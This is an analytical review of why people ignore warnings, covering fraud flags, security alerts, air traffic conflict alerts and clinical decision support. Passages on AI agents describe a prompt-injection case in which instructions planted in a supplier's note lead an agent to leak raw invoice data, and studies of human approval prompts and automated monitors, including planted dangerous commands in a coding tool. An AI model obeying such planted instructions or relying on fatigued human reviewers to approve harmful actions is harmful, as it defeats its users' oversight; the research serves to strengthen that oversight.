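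The interviews are good evidence of what analysts have come to expect, but weaker evidence that these expectations make them miss attacks. Alahmadi and colleagues did not test whether analysts overlooked real intrusions, and managers helped choose who took part. The analysts said they began with alerts from tools they trusted, as the checking rule implies for people who have more alerts than time. But Kokulu and colleagues found in an earlier interview study that people in these centres did not regard false positives as a major problem. The findings may differ partly because people define false positives differently, since an analyst who does not count benign triggers will report far fewer of them.

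### Systems that are nearly always right

A person can also learn not to check because the system almost never makes a mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, without adequate checking. Researchers often use "complacency" for one part of this bias, poor monitoring of a trusted system.

Suppose the bank's software missed one of the 10 frauds and flagged the other 9 along with the 200 honest payments. The missed fraud would be among the 9,791 unflagged payments. At 5 minutes per payment, a reviewer would need about 49,000 minutes on average, or 117 working days, to find one such fraud. Under the checking rule, she should let unflagged payments through without checking them. This is the right decision almost every time, but it means nobody would notice if the software started to miss more frauds.

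Even people who do look may look less carefully when they expect to find nothing. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a simplified version of screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when only one in 100 did, although the tools were no harder to see. When tools were rarer, people also gave up sooner on the images without them.

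Fleck and Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses happened because people who had pressed "no" hundreds of times pressed it again before they could stop themselves. In their experiment, people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that, in harder, more realistic images, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. Wolfe and colleagues concluded from other experiments, published in 2007, that people could distinguish rare targets from other objects as well as they could common ones, but demanded more evidence before answering "yes" when targets were rare.

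So learned expectations may also affect how the bank's reviewer judges the 84 flags she opens. About 1 flag in 21 is a fraud, a rate between the two lowest in the luggage experiment. If she missed 20% of these frauds, she would stop 3.2 a day on average instead of 4. The 20% is only an illustration, because reading an account history is very different from searching a picture.

In the classic experiment on monitoring automation, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people without pilot training operated a simplified flight simulation. They kept a moving target centred, managed the fuel, and supervised an automated system that detected and fixed engine faults. When the automation missed a fault, they were supposed to notice it on the gauges and fix it themselves. For some people, the automation fixed the same number of the 16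 faults in every 10-minute period, either 14 or 9. For others, it alternated between the two.

People caught 82% of the faults the automation missed when its reliability alternated between high and low, compared with 33% when its reliability was constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. The alternating automation was no less reliable than the average of the two constant levels. The simple form of the checking rule does not explain the gap, because p was about the same on average. One possible explanation is that when reliability changes, operators can also use a check to find out whether the automation is in a good or a bad period. When reliability is constant, they learn what to expect and then have little reason to keep checking how reliable it is.

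In a second experiment, people supervised the automation and had no other task. They caught nearly all the faults it missed, whether or not its reliability was constant, so a settled expectation alone did not make people miss faults. The extra tasks alone did not either, since the people with alternating automation had the same tasks and caught 82%. People did badly when they had both a settled expectation and other work to do. The checking rule can account for this through c, which is close to zero for someone with nothing else to do but higher for someone with three tasks, who has to neglect one of the others to check the gauges. Conklin and colleagues, who summarise the later research on trust in automation, likewise report that complacency is worse among people multitasking under a heavy load.

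The experiment therefore suggests that people stop checking more as competing work increases, and that their learned expectations determine what they stop checking first. The bank's reviewer might open every flag on a quiet day, even if flags have rarely mattered, but skip the kinds that are usually false alarms when she is busy. An investigator who saw only the busy day could blame her workload or her experience with false alarms, and either explanation would be partly right.

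### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

False alarms do not always lead people to ignore true ones, as a study of air traffic controllers suggests. The controllers' radar system raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 497 of these alerts at five American control centres. The researchers classified each alert as true or false and checked whether an aircraft then changed course, how long the change took, and whether the aircraft came closer together than the rules allow.

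Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with a higher share of false alerts were no more likely to miss true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft there came too close to each other no more often. Wickens and colleagues concluded that there appeared to be no cry-wolf effect.

The controllers' p was 53%, about 11 times the reviewer's. At that level, a check is worthwhile if the loss it could prevent is just twice as great as the effort of checking, and the loss here could be two aircraft full of people. Checking also takes little effort, because the controller is already watching the radar and can see where both aircraft are heading. Under the checking rule, controllers should have kept responding even at the centres with the most false alerts. The study is evidence against the claim that false alarms always make people stop responding, but it is consistent with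 the claim that people stop when checking is no longer worthwhile.

The controllers may not have depended on the alerts. Wickens and colleagues found that they often acted before the alert appeared, because they had already seen the conflict coming. If so, even useless alerts might not have slowed them down. The reviewer, by contrast, has no source of information about the 10,000 payments other than the flags. The comparison also covered only five centres, so it could have missed a small effect.

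### For whom is it rational to ignore alerts?

Conklin and colleagues describe submarine crew who come to treat their security display as background noise. They consider this rational, given how many false alerts the crew have seen, but catastrophic when an alert is real. It can be both, partly because the person who decides whether to check an alert seldom bears the whole loss from ignoring a real one.

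Suppose the average fraud takes a sum equal to the reviewer's pay for a five-day week, or 2,100 minutes of her time. For a customer who bears that loss, opening a flag is worth 2,100 × 10/210, or 100 minutes, which is 20 times the 5 minutes it takes. If the reviewer would suffer only an awkward conversation, which she would give up an hour to avoid, opening the same flag is worth less than 3 minutes to her, so she saves effort by leaving it unopened. The two calculations use the same p and differ only in L. The bank, in its own calculation, weighs wages against refunds and fines.

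Employers can change L for the person who checks, but this sometimes moves the problem to someone else. Some of the analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed worked for firms that monitor other companies' networks. They tended to pass on anything suspicious because they were afraid of fines or of looking incompetent. This protected them if an attack was real, but their customers received many more false alarms and so had the same reason to stop reading them.

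Ignoring alerts can also be a mistake by the reviewer's own standards, because her estimate of p may be wrong. Suppose she starts the job with no idea how often flags are correct and opens a random 20 of her first 210. There is a 36% chance that none of the 20 is a fraud. If she decides that the flags are worthless and stops opening them, she will never see the evidence that would change her mind. If she had found three frauds instead, she would have overestimated how often flags are correct, but she would have kept opening them and soon corrected the error, so mistaken distrust of the flags lasts longer than mistaken trust.

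How long a learned expectation lasts depends on what people find out about the alerts they ignore. A controller who disregards a true conflict alert will see the aircraft converge on the screen within minutes. A nurse will usually find out that a patient has deteriorated, though she may not connect it with an alarm an hour earlier. At the bank, the customer may complain weeks later to another department, which has no reason to pass the complaint on to the reviewer who closed the flag. An analyst who dismisses an alert about a careful intruder may never find out. In the last two cases, people's experience consists almost entirely of false alarms they checked and leaves out the true alerts they ignored.

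The reviewer's experience can also go out of date. If flags for payments to a certain online shop have been false for two years, she will reasonably close them on sight. If a thief then starts using that shop, she will dismiss those flags out of habit too, and the bank's records will show only that she continued to dismiss them.

Feedback can offset some of this. In their 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues gave people short practice periods when targets were common and people learned at once whether each answer was right. Afterwards, people were more willing to report a rare target, and this lasted for a while even without feedback. For submarine crews, Conklin and colleagues propose requiring someone to review a regular sample of the cases that the system would normally handle alone. At the bank, the reviewer could open 10 random flags a day that she would otherwise close, which would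 take 50 minutes. If 1 in 21 of them is a fraud, she will find one about every two days, and she will notice within a few weeks if that share rises sharply.

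## The explanation from how information is presented

A reviewer can have plenty of time, take every flag seriously and still release a stolen payment because the system doesn't show how the facts are connected. Suppose a flag concerns a £900 payment to a builder whom the customer has paid before. The records show that somebody logged in from a new phone on Monday, changed the builder's account number on Tuesday and sent the money on Wednesday. But these three entries are on different screens among 40 others, and each looks ordinary, because customers buy new phones and builders change banks. The reviewer would be far more likely to stop the payment if the flag included the fact that someone using an unfamiliar phone had changed the account number the day before the money was sent, even though the records already contain that information.

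If presentation is the cause, rearranging the same facts should change how many warnings people act on. Adding reviewers or removing false alarms would help less.

### Why fixed rules miss what matters

*Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 2002) makes the general argument. It distinguishes three descriptions of the problem. The first is clutter, which implies that designers should put less on the screen. The second is a shortage of time, which implies that they should automate some of the work. The paper favours the third, that people cannot tell which data are significant because significance depends on context. An item has meaning only in relation to other data and to the expectations and goals of the person reading it.

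A login from Spain, for example, is alarming if the customer used her card in a Leeds supermarket an hour earlier, but reassuring if she bought a plane ticket to Málaga last week and is now paying a Spanish hotel. A rule that ranks foreign logins high will waste the reviewer's time on the second case, and one that ranks them low will hide the first. Filtering has the same weakness, and the reviewer also cannot recover what the filter has removed. Sometimes the significant fact is that an expected event did not happen, such as a customer's salary arriving, so there is no item to rank.

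Woods and colleagues therefore hold that designers should first organise data to show the relationships, events and contrasts that matter in the particular line of work, so that people can then pick out what is important. At Milford Haven, where HSE criticised the lack of an overview screen, a display comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out might have exposed the false valve reading.

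The argument leaves room for some filtering. The bank's software reduces 10,000 payments to 210 and keeps every fraud, because its designers know what current frauds look like. A modern scoring system can consider many facts together, so it can treat the two Spanish logins differently if it has the ticket and supermarket records. It will still fail when the relevant context is outside its data or when thieves change their methods. But designers who organise a display have a similar problem, because they must decide in advance which relationships to show.

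### Approving an AI agent's next action

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how information is arranged separately from how much of it there is. The study looked at AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using software such as email and file storage. Many agents show an approval prompt before an action with outside consequences. The study examined prompts that look harmless because the evidence of harm lies in earlier steps. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then requests approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so only the file's history shows that sending it would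 break the user's instruction.

The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each of four interfaces to 20 of them. The first, a bare prompt, briefly described the next action, and the second added the action's exact details. The third also displayed the user's original instruction and a log of every event in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but it linked the relevant events and showed their combined effect just above the buttons. For report.csv, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and left people to judge whether the user had allowed this. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

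| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time (seconds) | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 | 44.3 |
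| Stated consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 | 43.0 |

People who had the log approved 27 fewer unsafe requests than people who had the bare prompt, even though they rated the work much more demanding. They approved only 5 fewer legitimate requests, so they were not simply refusing everything. The log helped because the bare prompt left out the evidence. Nobody could have worked out what was in report.csv from its name, however much time they had. The first two interfaces also omitted the user's instruction, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing that instruction rather than the history.

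The log increased the information load, but probably not beyond people's capacity, even though the workload score was higher. People had only 12 decisions to make, and Hossain and colleagues report no time limit.

When the queue is long, more unsafe requests could pass with the log than with bare prompts. Suppose 200 requests arrive in an hour, 100 of them unsafe, and any that the reviewer does not reach go ahead automatically. Suppose also that the median times were averages and that the reviewer's accuracy stayed the same. With bare prompts, she would get through all 200 requests and let 55 unsafe ones pass. With the log, she would reach only 93, and about 69 unsafe requests would pass, most of them unread. The log would be better than bare prompts only up to about 140 requests an hour, and the interface that stated the consequence only up to about 180.

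### What 80 volunteers can establish

The log and the fourth interface contained the same facts, so comparing them is the best test of whether presentation matters. People approved 10 fewer unsafe requests when the interface stated the consequence. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The results are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a small harm. To detect a difference of this size reliably, researchers would need roughly 450 unsafe requests per interface instead of 120. That is about 75 people per interface, and more if some people are consistently careless and others consistently careful.

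The researchers did not register their analyses in advance and describe them as exploratory. They examined several outcomes, so a favourable one could be due to chance. They also do not explain how they assigned people to interfaces, and with groups of 20, a few unusually careful people could shift a group's result. Half the requests were unsafe, compared with 1 in 21 of the bank's flags. People who rarely met an unsafe request might learn to approve everything, whatever the interface looked like.

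The benefit of stating the consequence may depend on the type of violation, though the groups are small and overlap. In workflows of 12 steps, where piecing together the history from a log takes the most effort, people approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests when they saw the stated consequence and 20 of 60 when they saw the log. But when the violation depended on a connection running through several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a connection.

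The statements that people read in the study were accurate, but in practice monitoring software would have to produce them. In a separate test without human reviewers, the researchers' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, successful attacks fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks. The monitor did worse with an incomplete record of events, detecting only 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Blocking the uncertain cases then stopped many legitimate tasks.

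### When more detail made people worse

In the approval study, people did better with more information. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found a case in which people did worse with more information. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York flats with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same estimate from the model. Some also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, and others did not. The formula used either two of the eight facts or all of them.

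One 726-square-foot flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not account for this unusual combination, so the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to its estimate. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the model's formula stayed closer to the inflated estimate than those who could not. The same thing happened in the second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high. On ordinary flats, seeing a formula based on two facts helped people predict the model's estimates but did not make them follow the model more closely.

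In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates for all the flats before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made a detectable difference. In the fourth experiment, some people saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula without the message again did worse. Among those who saw the message, the formula had no significant effect.

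Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the odd layout because the formula overloaded them. In the version published in 2021, they specify that they mean visual overload, which affects what people attend to on a display, rather than a strain on working memory.

The experiments do not show that the amount of information was responsible. The shorter formula added only a few numbers to the screen. If quantity were the cause, the longer formula should have made people worse at catching the mistakes, but the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of facts. People with the longer formula did make the worst estimates for ordinary flats, but that finding came from an unplanned analysis. In the second experiment, the largest gap between any two groups using the model was about $4,000, or 3% of the average price.

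The red message is also ambiguous evidence. It added text to the screen, so it did not work by reducing the amount to read. It directed people to the relevant facts, which would have helped whether the formula had distracted them or made the model's estimate seem reasonable. A better control would show some people an equally long list of irrelevant numbers instead of the formula. If they also overlooked the bathrooms, the likely cause would be the quantity of information or clutter.

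The researchers considered another explanation for the first two experiments, in which people had to guess the model's estimate before giving their own. Those who could see the short formula guessed more accurately, so they had a high figure in mind when they decided on a price and may have stayed close to it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the formula still made people worse in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step.

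The harmful effect appeared in three of the four experiments, but the same team ran all four, and no independent replication seems to have been published. The participants were online workers paid a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for catching a mistake, and a professional valuer might check more carefully.

The two studies added different kinds of information. The log gave people evidence they needed and lacked. In the pricing experiments, everyone could already see the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the formula competed with them for attention. By the same reasoning, the bank's reviewer would benefit from learning that someone had recently changed the builder's account number, but a list of the weights in the fraud software's formula might distract her from that change.

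### Quicker checks and misplaced confidence

A display can also make people feel more certain without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check an agent that operates a web browser. The agent produces a trace, a record of its plans and actions with summaries and screenshots. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used the agent for several tasks at once. Nine of them complained that the trace was wordy, repetitive or poorly divided. When they asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant who was ordering food believed a trace that listed three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two of them.

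The researchers then tried three kinds of summary with another 12 people. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary of what the task required. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. A flowchart encourages this mistake, because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried it out correctly.

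In the last study, 12 people used a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 of a standard deviation. The effect sizes are uncertain with so few people, but greater confidence with little change in accuracy is worrying because someone who feels sure has less reason to check again.

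Hossain and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since confidence matched accuracy better when their interface stated the consequence. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.143 with the stated consequence and 0.164 with the log. But a Brier score averages over all decisions, so it can improve while people become surer of their mistakes. Someone who is right 75% of the time and always 70% confident scores 0.19. If she becomes right 80% of the time and always 90% confident, her score improves to 0.17, even though her confidence when she is wrong has risen from 70% to 90%.

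A summary can be useful even if it sometimes misleads. Suppose good summaries let the bank's reviewer judge each flag in 2 minutes, so that she can open all 210, and she judges 9 of the 10 frauds correctly. She then stops 9 frauds a day instead of 4. However, she confidently releases the tenth, and is unlikely to look at it again because she has no time left. Hossain and colleagues recognise this danger and propose testing whether people notice deliberately wrong summaries.

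Full records do not guarantee careful checking. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which 17 developers described overseeing agents mainly through spot checks and rules of thumb. People who check this way will rely on whatever is easiest to see, so what appears at the top of the screen matters even when the rest is available below.

### Does good organisation only reduce the load?

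Someone who favours the capacity explanation can reply that a well-organised display works by saving time and effort. In the bank example, if a clearer screen cuts a proper review from 5 minutes to 2, the load falls from 1,050 minutes to 420, which is exactly the reviewer's capacity. The bank would get the same benefit from hiring the equivalent of one and a half more reviewers.

The reply is right that presentation partly determines load. But if every improvement from a better display counts as a reduction in load, regardless of decision times and workload scores, no result could count against the capacity explanation. The approval study gives mixed evidence on whether a better display reduced load. People took about 5 seconds less per decision when the interface stated the consequence, but their workload scores were almost the same as with the log (43.0 and 44.3). Hossain and colleagues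 suggest that the interface saved people some of the effort of connecting the events but not the effort of reading them.

To separate the explanations, researchers could give people a few cases, no deadline and a bonus for accuracy, and vary only how the facts are arranged. If arrangement matters only because it saves time, people with the badly organised version should take longer but do equally well. If they still miss more frauds, lack of time does not explain the difference. The bonus would discourage people from stopping early to save effort, and letting them take notes would make it less likely that they failed only because they could not hold all the facts in mind. Two further groups with 2 minutes per case would show how much the gap grows under time pressure.

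## Studies that test the explanations against each other

The competing explanations can account for the same missed warning, but they predict different results when one condition changes and the others stay the same. Suppose the bank's software flagged 20 frauds and 400 honest payments a day instead of 10 and 200. The predictive value would still be 4.8%, so the reviewer's experience would give her no new reason to skip flags. But she could still open only 84, so the share of frauds she found would fall from 40% to 20%. Suppose instead that the software flagged 5 frauds and 205 honest payments. She could open as many flags as before, but she would have to open an average of 42 to find a fraud instead of 21, and she might stop opening them.

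The table below gives the predicted effect of four such changes on the share of real alerts that people act on.

| Explanation | More alerts, same predictive value | Lower predictive value, same number of alerts | Same facts, better organised | More time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Falls once load exceeds capacity | No change | Rises only if checking takes less time or effort | Rises if people were overloaded |
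| Learned expectations | No change | Falls as people learn that fewer alerts are real | Little change, unless checking becomes easier | Little change |
| Poor presentation | No change | No change | Rises | Little change |
| Desensitisation | Falls as exposures add up | No change | May rise for a while because the alert looks new | No change |

The team and firm explanations concern who receives a warning and who has the authority to act on it, so they need other tests.

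In real systems, conditions rarely change one at a time. If the bank made its software more sensitive and it flagged 400 honest payments along with the same 10 frauds, the reviewer's load would nearly double and the predictive value would fall to 2.4%. Writers on the subject often combine the causes too. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) describes alert fatigue as progressive desensitisation caused by excessive, non-specific or poorly timed warnings. That description covers at least three rows of the table.

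### 1.6 million alerts in primary care

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues directly tested overload against desensitisation in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). They analysed how 112 primary care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) responded to about 1.6 million alerts at health centres in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013. Of these alerts, 1,266,325 were reminders about recommended care, such as a flu vaccination or cancer screening. The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. The other 326,203 alerts warned of a drug interaction or allergy. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

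Nobody had a validated way to measure overload from such records, so the researchers used indirect measures. They measured the amount of work by counting each clinician's patients and visits per year. They measured complexity by the number of alerts per visit and how many kinds of illness the patients had. Their measure of uninformative alerts was the share of repeats, which were alerts that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. For a typical clinician, about a quarter of reminders and about a third of drug alerts were repeats.

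They then compared clinicians with one another, adjusting for the other factors:

| Difference between clinicians | Difference in reminder acceptance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | −30% | −40% to −18% |
| Five percentage points more repeats | −10% | −14% to −5% |
| One more kind of illness per patient | −51% | −77% to +3% |
| 100 more visits a year | +1% | 0% to +2% |
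| One more drug alert per visit | +91% | +39% to +164% |

These are relative changes, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more reminder per visit. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year also made no difference. For drug alerts, the results for repeats and illness were in the same direction but were not statistically significant after adjustment. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so the acceptance rate could not fall much further.

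Ancker and colleagues concluded that the results fit overload caused by complex work and uninformative alerts. More reminders make it harder to pick out the relevant ones, and clinicians have to spend effort dismissing repeats. The size of the effect is about what we would expect if clinicians had time to act on only a fixed number of reminders per visit. A clinician who gets 3 reminders per visit and accepts 20% accepts 0.6 per visit, and one who gets 4 and accepts 14% accepts 0.56. But the totals would also be this close if most patients needed only a limited amount of extra care and the additional reminders were seldom worth accepting.

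### Why the repeats are ambiguous

The researchers' definition of overload includes part of the rival explanation. They counted uninformative alerts as a source of overload both because dismissing them takes effort and because people learn that they are unreliable. They also suggest that clinicians may respond to alerts at a rate that matches how often responding is useful, as people do with alarms in the laboratory. This is a learned expectation in the table of predictions, and it would reduce acceptance even when a clinician's workload is light.

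Clinicians do seem to learn little from repeated alerts. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009), Isaac, Weissman and Davis found that the odds of accepting a drug interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had taken the drug before. If clinicians accepted 10% of alerts about new drugs, they would accept about 0.3% of alerts about drugs the patient had already taken. A doctor who knows that her patient has taken two drugs together for a year without trouble has good reason to expect little from another warning about them.

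The clinicians in New York were also more likely to override a repeated reminder if they had overridden it the first time (88%) than if they had accepted it (52%). They may have been acting out of habit, or their original reason may still have applied, as when a patient refuses the same vaccine twice.

Low acceptance may also have caused the repeats. Suppose a reminder returns at every visit until the clinician accepts it. A clinician who accepts a quarter of the reminders she sees will see each one four times on average, so 75% of her reminders are repeats. A second clinician who accepts a fifth will see each one five times on average, so 80% are repeats. The second clinician's share of repeats is five percentage points higher and her acceptance rate is 20% lower, even though the repeats have had no effect on her behaviour.

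### What an average per clinician leaves out

Ancker and colleagues calculated one acceptance rate for each clinician in each year. These averages can show that clinicians who receive more reminders accept a smaller share of them, but not that any one clinician accepts a smaller share when more appear in a visit. Suppose one doctor averages 2 reminders per visit and accepts 28%, while another averages 4 and accepts 14%. The second doctor may accept 14% regardless of how many reminders appear in a visit, because she works in a district where many patients refuse vaccines. Researchers would have to compare her visits with one another to find out whether she accepts a smaller share when there are more reminders.

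The lack of an effect from annual workload is weak evidence against overload because a yearly total doesn't show how busy each day was. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 100 days and one who sees 10 a day for 200 days both have 2,000 visits a year, but the first has half as much time for each patient if their workdays are equally long. The records also had no information about interruptions or time pressure.

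Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, and those who received more reminders accepted 49% more drug alerts for each extra reminder per visit. These results are harder to explain by overload. If both kinds of alert competed for the same limited attention, more of one should have reduced acceptance of the other. Ancker and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured difference, such as how many drugs the patients took, might explain the result for reminders. If so, unmeasured differences between patients could also explain the 30% fall.

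### Does response decline with exposure?

The same researchers tested desensitisation by tracking 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for six reminders introduced during the study. If repeated exposure made clinicians less responsive, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. Only a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65 followed this pattern, and later in the season more of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the other three showed no clear pattern.

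This is some evidence against desensitisation to a particular message, but it comes from only six reminders. The health centres also had more than 90 reminders in use each year. Clinicians who had grown used to reminders in general might have treated a new one as familiar from the start, so their response to it would not have started high and then declined.

An earlier study, Embi and Leonard's *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012), did find a decline. It followed 178 doctors for 36 weeks as their record system alerted them to patients who might be eligible for a clinical trial. The doctors responded to about half the alerts at first and to about 35% at the end. Ancker and colleagues cite the decline as 2.7% a week, but Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives it as 2.7% every two weeks. The two-week interval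 fits the figures better, since 18 successive falls of 2.7% would take 50% down to about 31%, while 36 weekly falls would take it to 19%.

The study covered 907 of these alerts, or about five per doctor in eight months, which can hardly have overwhelmed anyone. Five would also be a surprisingly small number to cause desensitisation. The doctors may have lost interest in the trial, learned that few of the patients qualified, or referred the most suitable patients early on. Health Data Management's *Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* reports that referrals fell from about 33% to 9%, faster than responses did, which would fit a shrinking supply of suitable patients.

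*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence on repeated exposure. It followed one alert at a hospital campus in Singapore from its introduction in March 2017 until December 2018. The alert appeared when a doctor opened the record of a patient who was at risk of infection because they had had a urinary catheter for a long time. The doctor could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert until the next time they opened the record. The 1,152 doctors dismissed 91% of 66,049 alerts. They spent an average of 5.9 seconds on their first alert and 2.4 seconds by their 60th.

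Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of each doctor's habit, H, with a formula from research on learning:

H(next) = H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 if the doctor dismisses an alert and 0 if she acts on it, and α is a small number that sets how fast the habit forms. H starts at 0. If α is 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise H to 0.65, and acting on the next alert lowers it to 0.59. Within the same doctor's record, an increase of one standard deviation in H was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert, depending on α. Comparing each doctor only with herself avoids the problem with averages, because differences between doctors, such as one who always dismisses alerts, cannot produce the result.

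But a doctor could use the same formula to estimate how often the alert is useless, by setting a to 1 when the alert turned out not to matter instead of when she dismissed it. Since doctors tend to dismiss alerts that do not matter, the strength of the habit and the expectation that the alert is useless would rise together. To separate them, the researchers would have needed to know which alerts deserved a response. The shorter handling times are ambiguous too, because doctors received an average of eight alerts about each patient they treated, and a doctor who has already read a message seven times can recognise it in less than six seconds.

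Few researchers follow alerts for long enough to establish how clinicians' responses change over time. In *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025) found that 33 of the 70 data collection points in the studies they reviewed fell within six months of a system's launch.

### Comparing override rates

If overload were the main cause, hospitals with more alerts might be expected to have higher override rates. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, reviewed 17 publications and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. They saw no relationship between how often alerts appeared and the share overridden. The full review, in van der Sijs's thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order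 Entry* (2009), adds that this may be because so few studies reported both figures. The comparison drew on six studies, from hospitals and practices with different software and kinds of alert, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of alert volume.

Override rates can also change when nobody's behaviour does. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts. The rate could have fallen this much even if having fewer alerts did not make the pharmacists more attentive. If they had been overriding 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would then override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%.

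The response rate per alert can fall because there are more alerts, even if clinicians respond as often as before. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes a redesigned reminder that appeared 4.92 times per patient instead of 1.12. Clinicians clicked its link 0.67 times per patient both before and after the redesign, so their response rate per alert fell from about 60% to 14%. This could partly explain the effect of extra reminders in New York, where the researchers also measured acceptance per alert.

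None of these rates measures how many correct and important warnings people missed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians in its sample who overrode drug interaction alerts most often, and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. A useful test therefore needs warnings that the researchers know are real.

### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Researchers can get such warnings by planting them, as Anthropic, an AI company, did with users of Claude Code, its tool for letting an AI model write and run computer code. Before running a command, the tool can show an approval prompt or send the command to an automated reviewer that blocks those it classes as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two.

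A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed, and both allowed 110.

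Testers who encountered the command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer did equally well in long and short sessions.

The decline resembles the one in the desensitisation row of the table, but other causes could produce it. The testers may have become tired, which would reduce their capacity. They may have clicked "approve" out of habit before reading the command. Or they may have learned to expect that commands would be harmless. Someone who starts with no idea how often commands are dangerous could reasonably put the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1 in 7 after 5 harmless ones and at 1 in 52 after 50, using a standard formula for estimating probabilities from experience. If checking takes the same effort each time, she has much less reason to check the later ones.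 A short break should help if the cause is tiredness, a new design for the prompt should help if it is desensitisation, and a recent encounter with a dangerous command should help if it is a learned expectation.

The decline could also reflect differences between testers. Each tester encountered only one planted command, so the early and late groups were different people. If careless testers worked faster, they would have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before the command appeared. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or how it chose when each command would appear.

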